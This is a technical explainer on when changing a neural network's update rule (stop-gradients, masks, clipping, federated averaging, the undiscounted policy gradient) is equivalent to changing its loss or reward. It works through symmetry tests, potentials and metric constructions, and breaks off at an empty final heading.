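# When changing a neural network's update rule differs from changing its loss or reward

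## Losses, rewards, update rules and what counts as rewriting

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them a little at a time. In most training, a program scores how well the network does on some data, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, and adjusts the parameters to improve the score.

Developers who want a different network can therefore change the score, for example by adding a penalty for some unwanted output. Or they can leave the score alone and change how its derivatives reach the parameters, by blocking part of them, multiplying them by zero for some parameters, or removing the part that lies along a chosen direction. Sometimes a developer could have reached the same network by writing down a different score, but in other cases no such score exists. Whether a change to the update can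 be rewritten as a change to the score depends on the intervention and on which of at least four reasonable meanings "rewriting" has.

### Losses and rewards

Write θ for the full list of parameters. A loss L(θ) is a single number, computed from the parameters, that training should bring down, such as the average error on a set of labelled pictures. Its gradient ∇L(θ) lists the partial derivatives, one per parameter, each of which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient and repeats:

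θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η is a small positive step size. In practice a program estimates the gradient from a random batch of data, so each step is a noisy version of an expected step. Most of the theory deals with the expected step.

A reward is also a number, but it attaches to what the model does and not to its parameters. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains on rewards, lets a model act, scores the result, and adjusts the parameters to raise the expected score J(θ). The reward usually comes from outside the model, with no formula that a program could differentiate. The policy gradient gets round this. If a model picks action x with probability π(x) and earns r(x) for it, then J(θ) is the sum of π(x) r(x) over all actions, and since ∇π = π ∇log π,

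∇J(θ) = E[ r(x) ∇log π(x) ].

A program can therefore sample actions, compute for each one the direction in parameter space that would make it more probable, and weight that direction by the action's reward. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and two available actions. It takes the first with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The log-probability of the first action has derivative 1 − p, and the model takes that action a fraction p of the time, so the policy gradient is p(1 − p). This equals the derivative of the expected reward, which is p.

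Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, give the general form of the policy gradient for tasks with many steps. It weights each action by the expected sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards discounted. In their formal setting, neither the environment nor the rewards depend on the parameters θ, so θ affects the expected reward only through the model's actions. Any two parameter settings that produce identical behavior therefore have the same expected reward. A loss can differ between two networks that give the same output for every input, for example if it includes the sum of the squared parameters, a common penalty.

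### Stop-gradients, masks and projections

A stop-gradient leaves a value unchanged when the program computes the loss (the forward pass) but treats it as a constant when the program computes the gradient (the backward pass). *Advanced Automatic Differentiation in JAX*, Mikulik and Hessel's tutorial for the numerical library JAX, illustrates it with temporal-difference learning, a method for estimating how much reward will follow from a given state. The estimate for the current state should match a target, which is the reward just received plus the model's own estimate for the next state. In the tutorial's example, the estimate is −0.1 and the target is 1.1, so the squared error is 1.44. Differentiating every occurrence of the three parameters gives the gradient (2.4, −2.4, 2.4). With a stop-gradient on the target, the gradient is (−2.4, −4.8, 2.4). The loss is the same in both cases, but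 the first parameter moves in opposite directions.

An update that differentiates only some occurrences of the parameters is a semi-gradient. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as a function O(θ, θ′) of two copies of the parameters, with the differentiated occurrences in the first slot and the stopped ones in the second. The program differentiates O with respect to the first slot only, then sets θ′ equal to θ. The ordinary gradient of the loss would also include the derivative with respect to the second slot.

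Two parameters are enough to show most of what can happen. Take the loss

L(a, b) = ½(a − b)².

The gradient of the loss ½(a − b)² is (a − b, b − a), so ordinary gradient descent moves a and b towards each other. With a stop-gradient on b, the loss in two-slot notation is O = ½(a − b′)². Differentiating the first slot gives (a − b, 0), so training moves a towards b and leaves b unchanged.

A mask would have done the same. It multiplies each parameter's gradient by a factor, often 0 or 1, so the mask (1, 0) turns (a − b, b − a) into (a − b, 0). A projection would also have worked. It removes the part of an update u that lies along a chosen direction d of length 1, replacing u with u − (d·u)d, and d = (0, 1) gives the same result here. The three operations agree in this example but not in general. A projection can remove only the direction in which a and b rise together, for example, which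 no mask of zeros and ones can do. A stop-gradient can block one route by which a parameter affects the loss and leave another open, as in the temporal-difference case, where the same three parameters appear in both the estimate and the target.

Training code can also accidentally use a gradient that doesn't match its loss. *Same Loss, Different Gradients* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in existing code for training image classifiers. The loss contains Bessel functions, which are awkward to compute, so the code used one approximation for the loss and a separate rule for its derivative. The paper compares this code with a version that correctly differentiates the same approximate loss. Starting from the same state, the two versions produced bit-identical losses but different gradients, and their parameters drifted apart over 1,000 updates. Accuracy changed little, from 92.04%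 with the original code to 92.12% with the corrected version on the least imbalanced of the paper's CIFAR-10 image sets, and from 83.82% to 84.67% on the most imbalanced.

### The update field and the symmetry test

An update rule computes the next parameters from the current parameters and data. Averaged over the data, it gives an expected direction of change u(θ) at every parameter setting θ. The function u is called the update field and can be pictured as an arrow at each point of parameter space. For gradient descent, u(θ) = −∇L(θ). For the example with b stopped, u(θ) = (b − a, 0), which is the differentiated field with its sign reversed. A stationary point is a parameter setting where u(θ) = 0.

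An update field has an exact potential if a single fixed function of all the parameters has a gradient equal to the field everywhere, up to sign. A field without an exact potential is called non-conservative. The "potential" in potential-based reward shaping, a technique for modifying rewards, is unrelated.

A smooth field on the whole parameter space has an exact potential if and only if its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric everywhere. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the derivative of component i with respect to parameter j.

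One half of the test follows from the symmetry of second derivatives. If u is the gradient of a smooth function φ, the entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian of u is a mixed second derivative of φ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for smooth functions, so this entry equals the one in row j and column i. Nota and Thomas cite this as the Clairaut–Schwarz theorem and use its contrapositive to show that if the two entries differ at some point, u has no potential in any neighbourhood of that point.

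To prove the other half, we can build a potential φ(θ) by integrating u(tθ)·θ for t from 0 to 1. This gives the work the field does along the straight line from the origin to θ. If the matrix is symmetric, the derivative of φ with respect to parameter i is the integral of d/dt[t·uᵢ(tθ)] for t from 0 to 1, which equals uᵢ(θ).

Geometrically, when a potential φ exists, the work done between two points is the difference in φ between them, so the work around any closed loop is zero. The work around a tiny rectangle in the plane of parameters i and j is its area times the difference between the (i, j) and (j, i) entries of the derivative matrix. A larger loop can be filled with tiny rectangles, and the work along their shared edges cancels, so if the matrix is symmetric everywhere, the total is zero.

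The test requires both a parameter space without holes and a smooth field. If the space had a hole, a field could pass the test at every point and still have a nonzero integral around the hole. This seldom arises, because neural network parameters normally range over all real values. Smoothness causes more trouble because many networks use activation functions with kinks. The gradients jump at the kinks, so the derivative matrix does not exist there.

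For the differentiated field (a − b, 0), the derivative matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The off-diagonal entries, −1 and 0, are unequal, so the test fails at every point. Integrating the field around a loop also shows that it is not a gradient. Take the unit square, traversed from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back. Along the bottom edge b = 0, and the integral of a from 0 to 1 is ½. Along the top edge b = 1, and the integral of a − 1 from 1 to 0 is also ½. The vertical edges contribute nothing because the second component is zero. The total is 1, whereas a gradient would give 0, so no function of a and b has this field as its gradient. For the ordinary gradient (a − b, b − a), the vertical edges contribute −½ each, which brings the total to 0.

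In two-slot notation, the derivative matrix of a semi-gradient is the sum of two parts. The first part comes from differentiating O twice in the first slot, and it is always symmetric. The second, mixed part comes from differentiating O once in each slot. It need not be symmetric, so any asymmetry in the matrix comes from it. In the example, the first part has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the mixed part has rows (0, −1) and (0, 0). A stop-gradient therefore leaves the update without a potential exactly when the mixed part is asymmetric.

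With a single parameter the test cannot fail, because every continuous function of one variable is the derivative of its own integral. Peng and colleagues make this point about the mismatched rule in their classifiers. The rule depends on one distance for each class, and it loses its potential only when the class probabilities tie several such rules together. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (Goldstein, Uppal and colleagues, 2026) derives a field of the same form as (a − b, 0) from a method for training image generators. The field's second component is zero and its first depends on both parameters, so it fails the test almost everywhere. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves that the updates in a family of methods for learning from unlabelled images and video fail the test in general.

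### Four senses of "rewritten as"

To say that a changed update rule can be rewritten as a changed score may mean that one of the following exists:

1. a new loss at each step, whose gradient gives that step;
2. an exact potential;
3. a descent function, meaning a fixed function that falls along every training path until training stops, whether or not the update is its gradient;
4. a reward on behaviour, whose policy gradient gives the update.

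For any update rule, each step is also a gradient descent step on some loss. If the rule moves the parameters θ in direction u, the linear loss −u·θ, with u held fixed, has gradient −u, so one step of gradient descent on it moves the parameters along u. This works for every rule, so it doesn't show that a particular rule is equivalent to a change of loss. The linear loss also has no minimum, and the next step needs a different loss.

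Programmers nevertheless often write losses of this kind, because automatic differentiation software requires a loss. The gradient of Mikulik and Hessel's "pseudo loss" gives the temporal-difference update, up to a constant factor, if one ignores the target's dependence on the parameters. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy optimisation chapter of its teaching guide to reinforcement learning, does the same for the policy gradient. Its code multiplies each action's log-probability by the reward obtained, averages the products, and reverses the sign. With data freshly sampled from the current model, the gradient is correct at the current parameters. After one step it no longer has any connection to performance, and the guide warns that minimising this "loss" on a fixed batch of data will usually make the model much worse.

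An exact potential is a much stronger requirement, because the same function has to work for every parameter setting. The stopped example has none. But if training starts at (0, 1), b stays at 1 and only a changes. Along the line b = 1, the field is the gradient of ½(a − 1)², so gradient descent on this ordinary loss, with no stop-gradient, reproduces the whole path. Starting from (0, 2) would require the loss ½(a − 2)² instead. There is therefore an exact potential for each starting value of b, but none for a and b together. Two people could agree on the mathematics and still disagree about whether the stopped rule "has a loss".

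Freezing b in this way works only because b does not change. Mikulik and Hessel mention using stop-gradients to train some of a network's parameters with one loss and the rest with another. If a second loss ½(b − 3)² trains b, the differentiated field becomes (a − b, b − 3). Its derivative matrix is still asymmetric, and no single frozen value of b reproduces the path of a.

In the definition of an exact potential, "gradient" means the list of partial derivatives. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* that this list is the direction of steepest ascent only under the Euclidean metric, the ordinary way of measuring distance between parameter settings. A different metric gives a different steepest direction for the same loss.

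Having a descent function is a weaker condition than having an exact potential. *Man, Machine, and Mathematics* (2026) gives the standard definition of a descent function, which it calls a strict Lyapunov function. The function's gradient must have a negative inner product with the direction of change at every point that is not stationary. An exact potential with the right sign always satisfies this. In the stopped example, the original loss is a descent function. Under the stopped rule, ½(a − b)² falls at the rate (a − b)², half as fast as under ordinary descent, and it keeps falling until a equals b. With finite steps, it falls as long as η is below 2. A theorem in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) implies that the stopped update is steepest descent on that loss under a suitable metric.

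Not every field has a descent function. Under the field (−b, a), the parameters circle the origin forever, and no function can decrease all the way around a circle and return to its starting value. Shen and colleagues raise the possibility that semi-gradient updates could also loop without making progress.

Two update rules can share a descent function and still end at different parameters. In the example, if both versions start at (a, b) = (0, 1), ordinary gradient descent changes a and b by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum stays at 1 and training ends at (½, ½). The stopped version ends at (1, 1). Both runs lower the loss throughout and reach zero, but the difference in parameters could matter a great deal if the rest of a network uses b for something else.

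A reward on behaviour is the most demanding of the four. The reward is fixed and does not depend on θ, so the expected reward J(θ) is a fixed function of the parameters. A rule that follows the gradient of J therefore has J as an exact potential. The stopped example has no exact potential over a and b, so no reward reproduces it, whatever behaviour the two parameters control.

Some rules with an exact potential also cannot be rewritten as a reward on the output. Suppose a network outputs a + b plus a little random noise. Gradient descent on ½(a² + b²) has an exact potential by construction, but the loss is 1 at (1, 1) and 2 at (2, 0), even though the network behaves identically at both settings. Any expected reward on the output depends only on a + b, so it has the same value at both settings, and its gradient always changes a and b by equal amounts. This holds even if the reward is replaced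 at each step.

A reward can still match the behaviour that the stopped rule produces. The stopped run from (0, 1) ends at (1, 1), where the average output is 2. Training with a reward that falls with the squared distance between the output and 2 also brings the average output to 2, but from (0, 1) it raises both parameters equally and ends at (½, 1½). The outputs alone would not distinguish the two networks, although only the second run changed b.

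## The view that every effective update rule descends some loss

An effective update rule improves some measure of performance, and on one view that is enough for it to count as descent on a loss, even if it contains stop-gradients or masks. On this view, a developer who edits the update changes only how training measures distance between parameter settings, and therefore which direction counts as steepest. The view requires only the third of the four senses of rewriting, a descent function, because a theorem shows that any update rule with a descent function can be written as a form of gradient descent.

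### The theorem

Let g be the direction in which a rule moves the parameters at some setting, and let y = −∇L be the negative gradient of some loss L. A very small step along g lowers the loss at the rate y·g, so the rule reduces the loss when y·g is positive. Shoji and colleagues prove that some symmetric positive definite matrix M then satisfies Mg = y. If M serves as the metric, so that a small step s has squared length sᵀMs, then g = M⁻¹y is the direction that lowers the loss most per unit of length.

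With D parameters, the matrix is

M = yyᵀ/(y·g) + v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_(D−1)v_(D−1)ᵀ,

where the v's are any D − 1 independent vectors at right angles to g. Multiplying by g turns the first term into y and the others into zero, so Mg = y. To see that M is positive definite, take any nonzero x. Then xᵀMx is (x·y)²/(y·g) plus the squares of the products x·v. This sum could be zero only if x were at right angles to every v, which would make x a multiple of g, but then x·y would not be zero. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every metric with Mg = y has this form.

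In the two-parameter example, the loss is ½(a − b)² and the stopped update is g = (b − a, 0). The negative gradient is y = (b − a, a − b), so y·g = (b − a)², and the first term of M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The only direction perpendicular to g is the b axis, and taking v = (0, 1) gives M rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The same matrix works for all values of a and b. It gives a step that changes a by p and b by q a squared length of (p − q)² + q². The loss depends only on a − b, so for a given change in a − b, moving b adds length without lowering the loss further. The steepest direction therefore leaves b unchanged.

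The construction divides by y·g, so it breaks down as the angle between g and y nears 90 degrees. The ratio of a metric's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is one measure of how much it distorts distances. Shoji and colleagues show that for an angle ψ between 0 and 90 degrees, the smallest achievable ratio is (1 + sin ψ)/(1 − sin ψ). The ratio is 1 for a rule that follows the gradient, about 5.8 for the stopped example, where the angle is 45 degrees, and about 13,000 at 89 degrees. As ψ approaches 90 degrees, the smallest eigenvalue of this best metric goes to zero and the others grow without bound. At 90 degrees no metric exists, and the loss has stopped falling.

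The core of this result predates its application to learning. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* showed how to write differential equations that have a Lyapunov function in a common "linear-gradient" form. Shoji and colleagues extend the idea to the finite, noisy steps of real training.

A finite step can overshoot and raise the loss even if y·g is positive at its start. Shoji and colleagues therefore assume that each step lowers the loss, and replace the gradient with a "discrete gradient", a vector whose product with the step equals the actual change in loss. The same construction yields a metric. But a discrete gradient depends on both where the step starts and where it ends, and need not be the gradient of any function. To get the ordinary gradient back, they add a term for the loss's curvature to the metric. The sum is always positive definite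 if the loss is convex. Otherwise the step size must be small, and it must be smaller still as the curvature becomes more negative or the angle between y and g approaches 90 degrees. For noisy rules, a similar argument covers the average update.

The loss may also rise for a while. If it is always lower m units of time later, then its average over the next m units falls continuously, at the rate [L(t) − L(t + m)]/m, and this average can replace L. Shoji and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits using feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's own. The loss sometimes rose between steps, but its average fell. The averaged loss is a strange objective, however, because nobody could write it down without already having the rule. Its value at a parameter setting depends on where the rule will take the parameters next.

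### Preconditioners

Multiplying the gradient by a positive definite matrix P is called preconditioning. It doesn't move the stationary points, because ∇L·P∇L is positive wherever ∇L is not zero, so P∇L is zero only where ∇L is. If the loss has a single stationary point and training converges, it converges there with or without P. But if the loss has many minima, P can affect which one training reaches. For example, the minima of ½(a − b)² fill the line a = b, so the ordinary and stopped rules can start at the same point and finish at different ones.

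The best-known preconditioner is the natural gradient. In the narrower sense of the term, its metric is the Fisher information, which measures a parameter change by how much it alters the model's probabilities. Shoji and colleagues use the term for any positive definite M. Some choice of metric is unavoidable, as a one-parameter example from Surace and colleagues shows. Gradient descent on (x − 1)² from x = 2 follows x = 1 + e^(−2ηt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. Using √x as the parameter changes the metric, and gradient descent then gives x = 1/(1 − ½e^(−8ηt)). Both paths converge to 1, but when the first has reached 1.61, the second is already at 1.07.

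A mask is a preconditioner if all its factors are positive, but not if any factor is zero. Suppose the loss is ½(a − b)² + ½(b − 3)² and a mask holds b at a value other than 3. Training then stops when a = b, even though unmasked gradient descent would still move b towards 3. At that point the update g is zero but y is not, so no matrix M satisfies Mg = y. This cannot happen with ½(a − b)² alone, because the gradient for b is zero whenever the gradient for a is.

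### Changed rules with an explicit loss

Some rules that look like departures from gradient descent have an exact potential, which is more than the theorem guarantees. One example is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a limit B. Private training methods clip each example's gradient separately so that no one person's data can move the parameters far. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) studies this for generalised linear models, in which the loss on an example depends on the parameters only through a weighted sum of the example's features x. Each example's gradient therefore lies along x, and clipping changes only its length. This reduces the problem to a single variable, where a potential always exists. If the original loss is convex, the potential is too.

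In linear regression the new loss is a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) gives the switch point as an error of B divided by the length of x. The new loss can have a different minimum from the old one. Song and colleagues construct a logistic regression problem in which clipping below ¼ leaves the original loss above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink as the data grow.

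For classifiers with three or more classes, Song and colleagues prove that no single function has the clipped gradient as its gradient, even with only one training example. *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) gives the general condition for such a function to exist. Where clipping is active, the derivative matrix of the clipped gradient must be symmetric, which requires the gradient to be an eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The loss ½(a − b)² meets this condition everywhere, whereas ½(a² + 4b²) meets it only on the axes. Clipping a single gradient only shortens it, so the original loss still falls, even for ½(a² + 4b²), where the clipped gradient is not the gradient of any function. Averaging many separately clipped gradients removes this guarantee, because the average can point in a different direction from the original loss's gradient.

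Federated averaging trains one model on data held by many clients, such as phones. A server sends out the model, each client takes k gradient steps on its own loss, and the server averages the results. With k = 1 this is gradient descent on the average loss. Communication is slow, so in practice k is larger. In *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning*, Charles and Rush (2021) analyse a simplified version in which every client takes part in every round. They ask whether the map from a client's starting parameters to its parameters after k steps is the gradient of some function. If every client's map is, federated averaging is gradient descent on a surrogate loss.

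This holds when the clients' losses are quadratic, and for generalised linear models whose data vectors are orthogonal. The surrogate can have a different minimum from the average loss, which is the loss the server wanted to minimise. Suppose two clients have the losses ½x² and 2(x − 1)², whose average is lowest at x = 0.8. If each takes ten steps of size 0.1, the first covers 65% of the distance to its own minimum and the second 99%. The surrogate's minimum is the average of the two clients' minima weighted by these fractions, which is about 0.60.

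Charles and Rush also show that applying a gradient map repeatedly can easily produce a map that isn't the gradient of any function. The function a²b has the gradient (2ab, a²). Applying this map twice gives (4a³b, 4a²b²), which fails the symmetry test because the derivative of the first component with respect to b is 4a³, while the derivative of the second with respect to a is 8ab². This can happen even when the function is convex. The gradient maps of e^a and e^(a+b) each pass the test when applied twice, but the gradient map of their sum fails.

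Reinforcement learning for language models is a third case. Developers often train a model on questions with checkable answers, rewarding correct answers with 1 and all others with 0. Several algorithms do this but weight the sampled answers differently. The weights are usually justified as a way to reduce noise, but Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that they change the objective. Each algorithm raises the average of h(p) over questions, where p is the probability of a correct answer to a question and h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm.

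For REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, h(p) = p. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers and averages over them, has an h close to log p. GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, has an h close to 2 arcsin √p. The derivative of h determines how strongly each question counts. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, the derivative is 1 for p, 100 for log p and about 10 for 2 arcsin √p. At 50%, the derivatives are 1, 2 and 2. Davis and Recht also show how to choose weights that approximate a given smooth h.

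With a single question, every h gives the same optimization problem. With several questions, the best solution is still the same for every h if the model is flexible enough to answer them all correctly with probability 1. A less flexible model may have to do worse on some questions to do better on others, and then the best solution depends on h. These updates have an exact potential, but for a curved h that potential is not the expected value of any fixed reward, because an expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers.

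### Learning rules as solutions to a control problem

Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, go beyond individual algorithms and derive many rules from one objective. They start from the fact that a gradient step minimises the sum of a linear approximation to the loss and a penalty on the squared size of the step. They then extend this trade-off to the whole future path of the parameters, choosing the path that minimises

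∫ [ (1/2η)(θ̇ − f)ᵀG(θ̇ − f) + kL(θ) ] e^(−γt) dt.

Here θ̇ is the parameters' velocity, G is a metric, and k sets the weight of the loss. The drift f(θ) is how the parameters would move without any control, and γ sets how heavily the objective discounts the future.

With no drift and a large γ, only the near future matters and the best rule is gradient descent. A smaller γ produces momentum, which carries some of the previous movement into the next step. A non-Euclidean G produces natural gradients. If the learner must also infer the shape of the loss from noisy gradients, the result resembles Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts step sizes to the gradients' recent variability. Adding a term for uncertainty about the weights leads to behaviour like resetting little-used weights, which others had found helpful when a network learns many tasks one after another.

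These derivations support the idea that effective rules optimise something, but that something is a quantity that depends on the parameters' entire path. The loss need not fall along the best path. In one example with two valleys, it first rises so that the parameters can leave the shallower one. Vastola and colleagues also conclude that if the drift is not the gradient of any function, the best rule is not gradient descent on any objective, with or without momentum. With a rotating drift, the best path spirals and settles away from the loss's minimum. Their notion of "best" also leaves out memory and computing requirements, which matter a great deal when choosing an optimiser in practice.

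### When a descent function exists

The theorem of Shoji and colleagues assumes that an update rule reduces some loss and then gives a metric, so it cannot show that a rule has such a loss.

If a rule brings all nearby parameter settings to a stable point, a descent function exists around that point, by a general theorem that Surace and colleagues cite. For a linear field Aθ that draws every starting point to zero, one such function is the squared distance from zero, added up over the rest of the path. This equals θᵀPθ, where P solves PA + AᵀP = −I and I is the identity matrix. Shoji and colleagues use this function in a simulation with an asymmetric A, for which no exact potential exists. Such a function would also exist for a rule that reliably led to a useless network, because it measures only progress toward the stable point.

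A rule that returns the parameters to an earlier setting, like the circling field (−b, a), has no descent function. In *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules*, Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to show that no choice of metric and loss can turn a closed path into steepest descent. Closed paths can arise in federated averaging even when each client runs gradient descent. Charles and Rush construct two clients, each with a loss made of two capped quadratic bowls, for which federated averaging with enough local steps cycles from some starting points.

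Sandler and colleagues also tested a learned rule that was not derived from a loss. They searched automatically for rules by which neurons pass signals forwards and backwards, and found some that train image classifiers. These rules beat stochastic gradient descent over the first 50 steps, but it caught up after about 100 and kept improving. On a small network with 20 hidden neurons, a learned rule failed the symmetry test. They then looked for a constant metric under which such a rule would pass, using a network with five hidden neurons. Of 265 candidate matrices, four worked at all 100 further parameter settings, but none of these was positive definite. They tested the candidates individually, not in combination, so they could have missed a solution.

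Even if a complete search found no constant metric, it would not contradict Shoji and colleagues, because their metric may vary with the parameters. Such a metric exists wherever a learned rule lowers the classification loss.

### A metric built from the update

A metric that varies with the parameters can make an update rule steepest descent away from a minimum but fail at the minimum itself. The field (−a − b, a − b) spirals into the origin, and ½(a² + b²) decreases along the whole path. No constant metric M makes this field steepest descent on any loss, because M times the field passes the symmetry test only if the two diagonal entries of M have opposite signs, which a positive definite matrix rules out. A varying metric works everywhere except at the origin, where a smooth metric would be almost constant nearby and would meet the same obstacle. Surace and colleagues show that a suitable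 metric always exists away from the stable set, but that extending it to the set can fail even with one parameter. For the update −x and the descent function x⁴, the metric must be 4x², which is zero at the minimum and so not positive definite there.

A more serious difficulty is that M contains g. Computing the metric requires already knowing the update, so the rewriting predicts nothing new about the rule. Surace and colleagues raised this problem for theories of the brain. A metric on n parameters consists of n(n + 1)/2 functions, and Mg = y imposes only n conditions on them. For 1,000 parameters, that is 500,500 functions and 1,000 conditions. They argue that with so much freedom, the claim that a system follows a gradient loses predictive power unless something else constrains the metric.

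Their preferred remedy is to choose the metric M first, for example from the energy needed to change each synapse, and then check whether the rule is a gradient under it. A rule can fail this check, because M times the update must pass the symmetry test. The stop-gradient example fails under the ordinary Euclidean metric and passes under the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), but nobody would have proposed that matrix without first seeing the stop-gradient.

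## The view that some updates follow no objective

Several common update rules are not the gradient of any function of the parameters. This claim concerns the second sense of rewriting, an exact potential under the ordinary Euclidean metric, and all its proofs use the symmetry test. The best-known case comes from reinforcement learning, where programmers dropped a factor from the policy gradient and researchers kept calling the result the gradient of the expected reward.

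### Which stop-gradients leave a potential

In the two-slot notation O(θ, θ′), component i of the semi-gradient, gᵢ, is ∂O/∂θᵢ evaluated at θ′ = θ. A change in parameter j moves both slots, so the chain rule gives

∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂²O/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ + ∂²O/∂θᵢ∂θ′ⱼ.

In matrix form this is O₁₁ + O₁₂. O₁₁ is always symmetric, so a smooth O on the whole parameter space gives an exact potential if and only if the mixed block O₁₂ is symmetric wherever θ′ = θ.

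Entry (i, j) of the mixed block measures how the update to parameter i changes with the stopped copy of parameter j. In ½(a − b′)², the update to a depends on the stopped copy of b, but b gets no update, so the block is asymmetric and the semi-gradient has no potential. Adding the mirror-image term ½(b − a′)² makes the block symmetric. The semi-gradient is then (a − b, b − a), which is the ordinary gradient of ½(a − b)².

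With a single parameter, the mixed block is one number, so a potential always exists, but it may differ greatly from the loss. Take O = ½(θ − 2θ′)². When θ′ = θ, the loss is ½θ², which is lowest at zero. The semi-gradient is θ − 2θ = −θ, and its potential is −½θ². Descending this potential drives θ away from zero, and the loss grows without limit.

### The policy gradient without its outer discount

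Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its size, for some γ between 0 and 1. The gradient of the expected discounted return is

∇J_γ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ) ],

where Q(S, A) is the expected sum of the rewards that follow action A in state S, discounted from that moment on. The discount appears twice. Inside Q, it lowers the weight of rewards that come long after an action. The outer factor γᵗ lowers the weight of actions taken late in the episode. With γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 gets less than 1% of the weight of the first action.

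Programmers usually keep the inner discount and drop the outer one, as Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. The inner discount seems to be useful even when the goal is to maximize undiscounted reward. When Zhang and colleagues tried five values of it with the PPO algorithm on simulated robot tasks, the best value was always below 1, even though they measured performance by undiscounted reward.

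Nota and Thomas prove that the update without the outer discount need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an episode starts in state 1, where one action ends the episode with no reward and the other leads to state 2. In state 2, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The policy moves on from state 1 with probability σ(θ₁) and collects the reward in state 2 with probability σ(θ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The expected return is σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) without discounting and γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) with it, because the reward comes one step after the start. Dropping the outer discount gives the update

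F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂),  F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂).

The first component matches the gradient of the discounted return, and the second matches the gradient of the undiscounted return. The derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), while the derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁ is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). These derivatives differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂).

At θ = (0, 0), both values of σ′ are ¼. With γ = 0.9, the cross-derivatives are 0.05625 and 0.0625, a difference of 0.00625. With γ = 0, they are 0 and 0.0625. Since σ′ is positive everywhere, the cross-derivatives differ at every θ for any γ below 1, so F has no potential even in a small region.

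### The missing term

The asymmetry arises because the policy affects which states the agent visits, but the update treats those visits as fixed. Nota and Thomas show that the update equals Σ d(s)∇V(s), summed over states, where V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. The weight d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to it.

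Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, proves that Σ d(s)V(s) is exactly the undiscounted return J. By the product rule,

∇J = Σ d(s)∇V(s) + Σ V(s)∇d(s).

The update keeps the first sum and omits the second, as a stop-gradient on d would. It is therefore a semi-gradient of the undiscounted return, even though the code contains no explicit stop-gradient.

In the two-state example, d is 1 for state 1 and (1 − γ)σ(θ₁) for state 2. V is γσ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) for state 1 and σ(θ₂) for state 2. The omitted sum is (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), all in the first component, and is the credit that θ₁ should receive for bringing the agent to state 2. The mixed block has a single nonzero entry, (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is the difference between the cross-derivatives.

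The omitted sum vanishes if γ = 1 or if the policy has no influence on which states come up. A one-step episode has no outer discount to drop, because its only action has weight γ⁰ = 1. Davis and Recht study one-step training of language models, where the whole answer counts as one action, and the algorithms they analyse do have objectives.

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Nota and Thomas list further limits. Their theorem covers the expected update in tasks that end, with exact values of Q and data from the current policy. It doesn't cover updates that use a natural gradient, reuse old experience or add a bonus for randomness. The theorem is also consistent with the fact that PPO and similar algorithms follow the gradient of an ordinary function within one fixed batch of data. That function changes with the next batch, so these updates can be rewritten only in the first sense,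 with a new loss at each stage.

### What the published papers claimed

Nota and Thomas also checked how researchers had described these updates. To avoid picking cases by hand, they reviewed the papers behind all eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a public code library. All eight algorithms leave out the outer discount, but only one of the papers mentions the omission.

The paper on A3C, an algorithm that runs several agents in parallel, wrongly describes an update without the outer factor as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected discounted return. The paper on ACKTR, a variation of A3C, makes a similar error. The paper on SAC overstates an earlier result when it says that updates without that factor optimise average reward. Nota and Thomas judge three more papers misleading, two of them because they present the discounted gradient and then use a different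 update without explaining how the two are related.

These findings concern the papers' claims about gradients. Nota and Thomas point out in the revision that the findings do not show that all eight complete algorithms lack an objective. SAC, for example, trains on stored experience, so its update is not the one in the theorem.

### Training towards the worst policy

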